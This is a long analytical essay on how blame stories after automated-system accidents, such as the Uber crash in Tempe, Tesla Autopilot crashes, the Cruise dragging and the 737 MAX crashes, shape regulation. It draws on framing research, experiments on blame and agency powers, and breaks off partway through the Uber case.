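# How public blame stories after automated system accidents shape later regulation

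## What a blame story is and how an accident becomes a rule

After an accident involving an automated system, police officers, company spokespeople, investigators, journalists and politicians offer competing explanations, often before anyone has examined the machine. A blame story is a public account of this kind that names a cause and someone or something responsible, and so implies a remedy. Penalties, rules and sometimes new laws follow months or years later. The prevailing story may not have produced the rule, which may have been on its way already or may reflect only which agency had jurisdiction. Four cases allow a comparison: Uber's test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, the crashes of Teslas running Autopilot, the Cruise driverless car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The same uncertainty applies to the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026,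 where people are still arguing about the blame and officials are still writing the rules.

A 2018 false alarm in Hawaii shows how one accident can produce two blame stories. The state sent the public an emergency message warning of an incoming ballistic missile when there was none. According to *Developing Causal Stories*, part of an open textbook on public administration, the direct cause was human error, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. If the accident is an employee's mistake, the obvious responses are discipline and retraining. If it is a flaw in the system, the state should buy or write better software, and what happens to the employee hardly matters. Both accounts are true, but one starts with the sending of the message and the other with the delay in withdrawing it, and that starting point largely determines who is expected to fix something.

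Scholars of politics and communication call this kind of selection framing. *Blame Games* (Resodihardjo, 2023), a survey of research on what follows a crisis, uses Robert Entman's definition, in which framing an event means selecting parts of it and making them prominent in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or how to treat it. Entman joined these elements with "and/or", so a frame may offer a moral judgment but no remedy. A blame story goes further because it names a cause and a culprit, which together suggest what to do even if the speaker doesn't say it.

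### Four stories and their remedies

Four blame stories recur after accidents with automated systems. In the operator-error story, the driver, pilot or user in charge failed to do their part, and the remedy is to punish or train that person. In the negligence story, a company failed to take reasonable care in design, testing or supervision, which leads to damages or a recall. In the intent story, a person or the machine itself meant to harm or deceive, and the natural response is prosecution or the loss of a permit. In the structural story, incentives, competition or weak oversight made the accident likely whoever was at the controls, so only a change in the oversight system will prevent the next one.

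All four stories can be true of the same accident. The driver may have been looking away, the carmaker may have done little to hold the driver's attention, and the regulator may have required nothing better. The stories still compete because their remedies take money, work or liberty from different people, and because public attention runs out. Resodihardjo defines a blame game as a period that begins when people see an event as a crisis and ends when the public is satisfied with how those blamed have responded. By that definition, convicting an operator or dismissing an executive can end the game even if the machine's design doesn't change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over.

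Resodihardjo reports an argument by Annika Brändström and Sanneke Kuipers that people who see an accident as a one-off tend to blame someone at the operational level, which favors the operator-error story. People who see it as a sign of wider trouble tend to blame leaders and ministers, which favors the structural story. A second crisis of the same kind also favors the structural story and attracts more blame, since those in charge could have learned from the first. Blame depends too on the amount of avoidable harm and on reputation, because a respected organization is harder to attack.

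### Stone's causal stories

In an influential 1989 article in *Political Science Quarterly*, "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a problem for government only when people come to believe that human action caused it and could change it. Advocates therefore fight over causes, because attributing a harm to human action rather than fate means there is someone to blame and something to be done.

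Stone sorted causal stories into four types, which differ in whether anyone acted with a purpose and whether anyone wanted the result:

- **Accidental** causes involve neither purpose nor wish. The examples in *Developing Causal Stories* include fires, hurricanes and some ill health.
- **Intentional** causes involve both. A person or group knowingly did harm, as when cigarette makers went on selling after they had evidence of the danger.
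- **Inadvertent** causes are deliberate actions with unwanted results. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 aimed to close gaps in achievement between American schoolchildren, and it also led schools to teach to the test at the expense of art, history and music.
- **Mechanical** causes work through an intermediary with no will of its own, which people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to bring about a result. Stone included humans who act like machines, such as an official who applies a policy to the letter and uses no judgment.

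The negligence story mostly fits Stone's inadvertent type, because the company meant to build a useful product and hurt someone through lack of care. The operator-error story usually fits it too, since a driver who glances at a phone does so on purpose but does not want a crash. This is a real limitation for studying accidents, because the two stories have opposed remedies, and classifying a harm as inadvertent does not establish whether the driver or the company's engineers were careless.

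The intent story fits the intentional type, but not as closely as the shared name suggests. The cigarette makers knew their product caused harm and kept selling it, but they did not want their customers to fall ill. A company that learns of a hazard in its software and keeps selling the software is in the same position, on the border between negligence and intent. Lawyers dispute which side such cases fall on because the penalties for intent are heavier. The four types also don't cover a machine that means to deceive, because Stone defines a mechanical cause as one in which the machine has no will of its own.

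The category of mechanical causes fits automated systems less neatly than one would expect. The textbook puts the Hawaii alert in this category because of the software flaw. That is doubtful on Stone's definition, because people had designed the system to send and correct warnings, and nobody had designed it to delay a correction. When a machine does what its makers intended, the inquiry turns to the makers, whereas a malfunction can pass for bad luck. Bad luck belongs to the accidental type, which competes with every blame story because it leaves nobody to blame. Resodihardjo notes that the "act of God" defense is becoming less common as the public relies more on government to prevent and manage risks. It should be weaker still for a machine that somebody built and released.

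The structural story fits worst. It is closest to the inadvertent type, since a regulator may hand safety checks to a manufacturer to save time and end up with poor checks. But no one adopted competition between companies as a policy, and no single action started the chain of events. Stone recognized such complex causes, rooted in institutions and history, but thought them of little use in politics because they offer no single point of control and no plausible person to hold responsible. Resodihardjo reports a more specific reason from Tim Heinkelmann-Wild and Bernhard Zangl's work on the European Union. When many bodies share in making a policy, it is hard to establish who was responsible, and attention moves to whoever carried the policy out. No one has yet shown that this holds outside the EU. The structural story therefore starts at a disadvantage, and when legislators do change the oversight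 system after an accident, the change needs a particular explanation.

### From first statement to enforcement

The path from accident to rule usually begins with a statement by the police or the company. Resodihardjo, following the political scientist Christopher Hood and colleagues, sets out three positions that an accused party can take: there is no problem, there is a problem but it is not ours, or there is a problem and we are responsible. Researchers commonly assume a staged retreat, in which the accused start with the most defensive position and give ground only when it fails to reduce the blame. They also assume that responding defensively to heavy blame angers people and makes matters worse. A party that admits the problem but denies responsibility has to shift the blame up to superiors, down to subordinates, sideways to other agencies, or out to enemies and the press. For the maker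 of an automated vehicle, shifting blame down means blaming the test driver or the customer.

Evidence then comes out and can force the retreat. After an accident with an automated system, much of the record consists of sensor data, software logs and internal messages, and the company often holds all three. Official investigators can compel the company to hand them over. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal body that investigates transport accidents, may subpoena records and witnesses, take possession of wreckage, and decide alone when and how anyone tests the evidence. It may also admit the company as a "party" to the investigation, because the company's engineers understand the product. In return, the company must share the findings of any internal review of its own procedures, may not send lawyers or insurers'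 representatives, and can lose party status for withholding information. The arrangement gives the NTSB expertise it lacks, but makes it rely on people whose employer could be badly harmed by the findings.

The official investigation comes next. Its scope is open to framing because, as Resodihardjo points out, the terms of reference determine which actors and which aspects of the event an inquiry will cover. She also describes a conflict between learning and accountability, since people who fear dismissal are less willing to explain what went wrong. The NTSB's rules address that conflict by keeping blame out of its investigations. The board determines the facts and one or more probable causes, and the proceedings have no adverse parties. Blame is harder to keep out outside the board, because journalists and lawyers can quote an official probable cause as a verdict.

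Someone must then choose a forum, and different forums can use different stories. A prosecutor needs a defendant and, for most serious charges, proof of a blameworthy state of mind such as recklessness, so the operator-error and intent stories are useful and the structural story is hardly useful at all. The negligence story works best in a civil court, where the plaintiff must tie the injury to a defendant's failure of care or to a defective product. A safety regulator can act on a defect or an unreasonable risk without proving that anyone was careless. Only a legislature can rebuild the oversight system itself, and it can do so without finding anyone at fault. The forum can also change the story, because once a prosecutor has charged a driver, the news is about the driver. This makes it hard to infer cause and effect from the order of events, and theories of when accidents change policy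 disagree partly over that difficulty.

A formal remedy still needs enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* gives a combined completion rate of 67% for recalls between 2010 and 2014, so about a third of the recalled vehicles were not repaired. Companies can also appeal against penalties, or comply in a way that changes little. The steps do not always come in this order. Investigations often last a year or more, and regulators, prosecutors and legislators may act before they end, based on whichever story is current at the time.

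### What the agencies can order

Four agencies recur in the American cases, and none of them can impose every remedy.

The NTSB can compel evidence, determine probable cause and recommend changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Its investigations do not determine rights, liabilities or blame. Its one judicial role, by its own account, is to hear appeals against civil penalties and certificate actions by the aviation regulator.

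The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards and can order the recall of a defective vehicle, but it does not approve vehicles before they are made. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation, for whom NHTSA acts, first notifies the manufacturer of an initial decision that a defect exists, publishes that decision, and hears the manufacturer's arguments. If the Secretary's final decision is that the vehicle has a safety defect, the Secretary must order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy it. NHTSA explains that manufacturers start many recalls themselves. The law requires them to do so when they learn of a defect and decide in good faith that it is related to safety. On that wording, a manufacturer that sincerely blames careless drivers for its crashes does not have to report a defect until the regulator decides otherwise,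 so the operator-error story has a direct legal use.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can impose civil penalties and can suspend, amend, revoke or deny the certificates that aviation companies and pilots need, but the NTSB can review these decisions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Unlike NHTSA, the FAA approves a design before the product enters service, so its earlier approval can become part of the blame story after a crash.

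The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can grant, suspend or revoke the permits that companies need to test or deploy automated vehicles on the state's public roads, but it cannot order a federal recall or act outside California. Text adopted by the DMV bars deployment until it has approved an application. Under the September 2024 version of the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the department ordinarily gave 30 days' written notice before withdrawing a deployment permit. *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit*, in the same code, allowed it to withdraw a testing permit for, among other grounds, any act or omission by the company or its staff that made testing an unreasonable risk. The state's 2026 rules also allow revocation for unreasonable risk or an "imminent hazard", but according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech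 they don't define "unreasonable risk". Without a definition, officials have to judge each accident partly by how people describe it.

### The four cases

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the street. The car had an automated driving system, which is intended to do all the driving within set conditions, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

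Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. It steers and brakes, but a human must keep watching and remains responsible. On May 7, 2016, a Model S with Autopilot engaged drove under a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. On April 25, 2019, another Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

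In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled toward the curb, dragging the woman underneath it about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 aboard. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that could push the nose down without pilot input.

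## How people divide blame between a human and a machine

Psychologists have tested whether people tend to blame the operator even before a company or police officer suggests it. If they do, people need less evidence to accept operator error than to accept other explanations, and the early focus on drivers and pilots after an accident comes partly from the public's own tendency, not only from what companies and police say.

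### When both drivers make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the most detailed test. It reports five studies run between November 2016 and March 2019 with about 4,900 participants in the United States. Each participant read about an invented crash that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who monitored the primary driver and had to step in after an error. Either could be a human or a machine. A human supervising a machine corresponds to Tesla's Autopilot, and a machine supervising a human corresponds to Toyota's Guardian, which can override the driver in an emergency.

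The crash happened in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver held a course that would kill the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. In the first three studies, participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, using 100-point scales. For the machine, they rated either the car itself or the company that made it.

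When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver. In the first study, the driver at fault scored 64 points higher for blame than the other, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both had made a mistake, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine.

That gap arose because participants blamed the machine less when a human also failed. In the first study, they gave the machine an average of 68 points of blame when machines filled both roles, 57 when it drove and a human supervised, and 53 when a human drove and it supervised. The machine's behavior was the same in each comparison. In the second study, a fully automated car with no human driver received 76 points, compared with 60 for a machine with a human supervisor. This is largely what Elish's moral crumple zone would predict, although the humans in these scenarios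 had enough control to prevent the death.

The size of the effect varied a great deal between the five studies:

| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | Short scenario | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | Short scenario | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | Dilemma: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
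| 4 | 375, recruited online | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Mock news article | 2.6 |

Awad and colleagues stress that the human received more blame than the machine in every study, and from 33 of 40 demographic subgroups in the last one. But a gap of 2.6 points is very small on a scale where the machine averaged about 66, so the representative sample came close to blaming the two equally. Studies 4 and 5 had the same design, so the gap probably shrank between them because the participants were different.

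From these results Awad and colleagues forecast that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both the human and the machine had erred, and that public pressure for regulation might be lacking. They suggested that federal rules might have to set the standard instead. As a precedent, they cited the period before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on negligent drivers and manufacturers had little liability for injuries to occupants. They also took press attention to the drivers in the fatal Tesla and Uber crashes as a sign that their findings hold outside the laboratory. Three of the studies predate the Uber crash, so it could not have influenced those answers. But two crashes are a small sample, and what reporters emphasized is weak evidence of whom readers blamed.

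### When the driver could not have reacted

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested something closer to the moral crumple zone. They divided 250 online participants evenly among five versions of a story. In every version, a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time met a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over at once, but the driver failed to do so and the car crashed. In one version the driver had been paying attention. In the other four the driver had been distracted, briefly or for longer, either by choice (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or because their mind had wandered to dinner or holiday plans.

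Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower out of 100 than an attentive driver's, and they connected lower awareness with less ability to avoid the crash. But they did not blame drivers detectably less for seeming less able to react. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered no less than one who had chosen to read the news. They rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's.

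Research on supervision shows that people are poor at staying alert while a machine does the work, which makes this judgment of the driver harsh. But the question asked broadly about responsibility, which could be legal, moral or causal. Manufacturers' terms of use require the driver to be ready to take over at any time, so some participants may have answered according to what they thought the rule was. The groups were also small. Beckers and colleagues estimated that distraction added 10 points to the driver's responsibility, with a 99% confidence interval from almost zero to more than 21.

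### Results that put the blame on the machine

Other experiments have found the opposite. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants in an experiment on semi-automated cars were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human. The scenarios attributed each crash either to the human or to the automation, according to PropertyCasualty360's *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021), and this explains much of the difference. The conflict is therefore with Awad and colleagues' results for a single mistake, where they found no reliable difference between humans and machines. Participants in the newer experiment were more willing to shift blame to others when the human was at fault than when the automation was.

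Edmond Awad also co-wrote one of the contrary papers, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021). Its two studies compared how much people blame an automated vehicle that makes a mistake with how much they blame a human driver. People took the difficulty of the situation into account, but they blamed the automated vehicle more, whether or not the situation was especially hard for machines. This fits the earlier finding better than it first appears to, because no human shared the driving with the automated vehicle in these studies.

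*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* reports the same pattern. Its 396 participants divided blame among the vehicle's user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on the user and a great deal on the manufacturer and the government. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe. By contrast, Beckers and colleagues offered only the driver, the car and its maker as options, and Awad and colleagues offered a similar choice, so their participants could not choose the structural story by blaming a regulator.

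People have held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible despite their lack of control, partly because they expected occupants to foresee possible harm, according to research reviewed in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026). *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) links blame to how capable people think the vehicle is.

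Together, the experiments suggest that the operator-error story depends on having an operator who also failed. That story should be easy to tell about the Tempe and Tesla crashes, where someone sat behind the wheel. It should have been harder to tell about the driverless Cruise car in the San Francisco crash, although people could still blame the human driver of the other car.

### How reporters describe ordinary crashes

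The researchers told participants in these experiments exactly who had made a mistake, but the public usually learns about a crash from a short news report, often written before anyone knows who was at fault. In *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues (2019) examined 200 such reports from American local news outlets, half about pedestrians and half about cyclists, all from February and March 2018. They coded 416 sentences that described a collision, recording whom each sentence was about and whether it identified who or what did the hitting.

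About a third of the sentences named no agent, as in "a pedestrian was hit". When a sentence did name one, the pedestrian or cyclist was still its focus 74% of the time. When reporters mentioned the other party, they referred to a vehicle in 81% of cases and a driver in 19%, and 27% of the articles never mentioned a driver. A third of the articles included a detail implying that the victim could have avoided the crash, such as crossing outside a crosswalk. Earlier psychological research had found that readers put more blame on the focus of a sentence and less on an agent the sentence leaves out.

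News reports also tended to present each crash as an isolated event. Only 6% were mainly about a wider pattern, 7% mentioned road design, and none quoted a planner, traffic engineer or other road safety expert. The information came almost entirely from police officers. Ralph and colleagues attribute this to reporters who have little time and rely on police reports, and to police training that discourages officers from implicating a driver they have not charged. They see no intent to blame victims. Some of the counts are unreliable because the four coders often disagreed about which sentences lacked an agent and which details implied that the victim was at fault.

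The advice not to treat the car as the actor in a crash is harder to apply to automated cars. Hannigan (2021), in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, points out that nobody would write "person hit by hammer", but makes an exception to this advice once self-driving cars are available. When a car drives itself under supervision, "the car hit her", "the operator hit her" and "the company's car hit her" can all be accurate, and each favors a different blame story.

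Less is known about how reporters make that choice. *What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes?* (King, 2023) analyzed local news accounts of 202 fatal Tesla crashes, but it counted topics and keywords instead of measuring blame. The word "fire" appeared in 30% of the articles.

### What a change of wording does

Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and two colleagues tested whether these habits affect readers by giving each of 999 people one of three versions of an invented story about a driver who hit and killed a pedestrian. The first version focused on the pedestrian, called the event an accident and mentioned the victim's dark clothing. The second made the driver the subject, under the headline "Driver hits, kills pedestrian on east side". The third, thematic version kept that wording and added that this was the city's eighth pedestrian death of the year, on a street with fast traffic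 and too few streetlights. BikePGH's guide for journalists, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), reproduces the texts.

Moving the focus to the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%, according to BikePGH, which does not specify whether this is a relative or percentage-point change. An extract from the paper in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019) describes the other effects. The driver-focused version increased blame for the driver and willingness to punish. Compared with that version, the thematic version slightly reduced blame for the driver and moved blame to other factors. It also raised support for pedestrian infrastructure, enforcement and lower speeds, and lowered support for an educational campaign.

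Von Schneidemesser and Caviola (2025), in *Language Matters*, measured the size of each effect in a German replication. They recruited 1,537 people to match the German population by age, gender, income and region, and gave each person one of three comparable articles. Participants divided responsibility into shares totalling 100%, chose penalties on the assumption that a court had sentenced the driver, and rated several safety measures.

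| Average share of responsibility, or share of readers in favor | Usual wording | Driver-focused | Driver-focused with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility: driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Responsibility: pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Responsibility: other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| No penalty for the driver | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Loss of driver's license | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
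| Jail | 13.1% | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| Safe-walking campaign | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |
| More police checks | 65.4% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Safer street design | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

The first two columns give the cleaner test of wording, because those articles report nearly the same facts. Assigned responsibility differed by less than five points between them. The shifts in the last column were larger, but that article also changed the information readers received. It added that the site had no pedestrian crossing and that drivers there often broke the speed limit, and it left out the initial finding that the driver had overlooked the pedestrian. Learning that drivers often speed on a street gives readers some reason to suspect this driver, so part of the change is an ordinary response to evidence. The American experiment has a similar weakness, since only the first version mentioned dark clothing.

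Effects on policy support were much smaller than effects on blame. Between the first version and the last, support for safer street design rose by 5.7 points, and support for a specific rebuilding plan with fewer parking spaces rose from 76.1% to 79.7%. Neither change was statistically significant. The rise in support for police checks and the fall in support for the walking campaign were both significant. Political differences may also explain some of these changes, because supporters of the far-right AfD made up 24% of the first group and 19% of the last. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola consider that imbalance too small to explain their main results, but their view is more convincing for blame than for street design.

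In the German study, context increased blame on both the driver and other factors, and support for taking away the driver's license rose far more than support for changing the street. The thematic version in the American study slightly reduced the driver's share of the blame. A journalist who adds structural facts to a crash report therefore can't count on readers to shift their support from punishment to prevention, at least when some of those facts also reflect badly on the driver.

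### Public mood after the 2018 crashes

Studies of social media have the advantage of recording reactions to real accidents. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after two fatal crashes in March 2018: the Uber crash in Tempe and one involving a Tesla Model X on Autopilot. The negative share of tweets about "self-driving" or "autonomous" technology rose from 14% to 46%. Among tweets about Uber, it rose from 19% to 30%, and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%.

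The timing makes it likely that the crashes caused most of this change, but we can learn little about blame from this measure. A tweet that calls the safety driver careless and one that calls Uber reckless both count as negative. A neutral report that a car killed someone would probably also count as negative because of its wording. The two crashes also came too close together to separate their effects.

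Surveys found a smaller shift. In April 2018, the motoring organization AAA found that 73% of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from 63% the previous December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). The figure had been 78% in early 2017, before either crash.

The effect of crashes on public sentiment is less clear over a longer period. In *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment*, Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify about 508,000 emotionally worded tweets from 2012 to 2021 on a scale from −1 to +1. They conclude that the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 caused a lasting turn to negative sentiment and that the Uber crash caused a further fall. The average fell from 0.024 to −0.062 after the first crash and to −0.147 after the second. But it had already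 fallen from 0.124 to 0.024 after May 2014, when Google announced plans to put 200 automated vehicles on the road. That was the largest of the three falls, and no fatal crash preceded it. The model also misclassified about three in ten of its test tweets.

Cruise's crash shows how some people respond to a company's own account of who is to blame. Testa, Ciacci and colleagues (*Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, 2026) studied 29 posts by Cruise on X and 433 public replies. The company's early posts mainly shifted responsibility to others, including the hit-and-run driver. Software rated 59% of the replies positive and 21% negative, and sentiment was positive in October 2023 even while Cruise was deflecting blame. But people who reply to a company's posts don't represent the public as a whole, and the software scored individual words, so it could easily miss sarcasm.

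The replies peaked on October 24, the day California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, three weeks after the crash. Cruise also posted most on that day, which would have drawn more replies. Even so, the timing suggests that official action can set off public debate as well as follow it. Public attention is also brief compared with rulemaking, which can take years. Safe-D, a transport research program, found that Twitter discussion of crashes starts and ends soon after the crash or a major news event.

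### From a reader's answer to a rule

Most of this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes on an invented case. Awad and colleagues paid their online participants between 30 and 60 cents, and the typical participant in the first three studies was in their early thirties. Those researchers argue that judging strangers in a hypothetical story is fairly similar to judging strangers in the news, and they may be right. The bigger difference is that participants in the blame experiments received settled facts, while after a real accident the parties dispute whether the machine failed at all. Participants in the wording experiments also never read a second article that contradicted the first.

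People with the power to decide may also judge differently from the public. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* found in experiments on fault and damages that judges were biased against autonomous vehicles, whereas Awad and colleagues forecast lenient juries. Jurors hear days of testimony and receive legal instructions, and a real jury eventually considered how to divide fault between a driver and Tesla for the Key Largo crash. Regulators are further removed from questions of blame, because NHTSA's recall orders do not depend on who was careless. Public blame can change what such an agency does only indirectly, such as through pressure from legislators, a company's fear for its reputation or the agency's choice of which crashes to investigate. None of these experiments measured those indirect effects.

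## The Uber crash in Tempe and the blamed operator

In Tempe, both the machine and its human supervisor failed. Experiments have found that people blame the human more in such cases. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person convicted of a crime, although federal investigators also found serious failings at Uber and in Arizona's oversight. The case is therefore a good test of whether blaming an operator takes pressure off a company and its regulators.

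### The last six seconds

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and camera footage. Shortly before 10 p.m., the modified Volvo was traveling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on its second lap of a test route. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, outside a crosswalk.

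| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Has just looked down toward the center console |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
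| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Hold ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
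| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early but never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect such crossings. The car slowed slightly before the final second because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because it had detected her.

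Uber's engineers had also ruled out emergency braking in this situation. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers.

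The Volvo had its own automatic braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research in Britain ran a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

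Vasquez's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the console, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone.

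### From the victim to the operator

Blame fell first on Herzberg. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been hard for a human or a machine to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Moir initially thought Uber was probably not at fault. Two days later the police released video from the car. The outside view shows Herzberg emerging from darkness about two seconds before impact, which seemed to support Moir. The inside view shows Vasquez looking down.

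The recording's outside view was misleading. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found considerably better visibility. On March 22, police drove the same car toward an officer standing with a bicycle, and the driver could see her from 637 feet away. That driver was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so 637 feet is a generous estimate for an ordinary driver. But a car at 45 mph covers only about 130 feet in two seconds, far less than the test distance.

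The victim-centered account did lead to a physical change to the site. A brick pattern on the median had looked like a path, although there were signs against crossing there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks and added more signs.

Evidence against Uber came out before most of the evidence against Vasquez. In May 2018 the NTSB reported in its preliminary findings that the car's sensors had registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. In June the police published Vasquez's streaming records and concluded that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash. Three months earlier they had described it as unavoidable, and neither account made Uber the main culprit.

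The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation, without giving detailed reasons. She recommended further expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would have seen. The case then returned to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. Vasquez initially pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk, so her conviction did not require proof that she caused Herzberg's death.

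Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no criminal or civil jury considered whether the company had taken reasonable care.

### One report, several headlines

The NTSB ranks a crash's probable cause above its contributing factors. In this case, it determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Three of the five contributing factors were Uber's: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the loss of attention when people supervise a reliable machine). The board traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other two were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight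 of testing.

The board most likely put Vasquez first because hers was the last safeguard to fail. The order doesn't show how much each failure mattered. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but so might the Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had switched off, or the second operator it had removed from its cars about five months earlier. The board itself attributed Vasquez's distraction partly to automation complacency. It called prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of such complacency and found that Uber's safety culture had created the conditions for it.

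Journalists could therefore draw different accounts from the same findings. Claims Journal (2019) reported the operator's distraction as the "immediate cause" and Uber's lax safety program as a contributor. FreightWaves named the company in its headline, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. Two weeks earlier, when the NTSB had released its factual findings but not its conclusions, WLRN had focused on the software in its headline, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). In *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place...*, NACTO, an association of city transportation officials, praised the board for focusing on "systemic causes".

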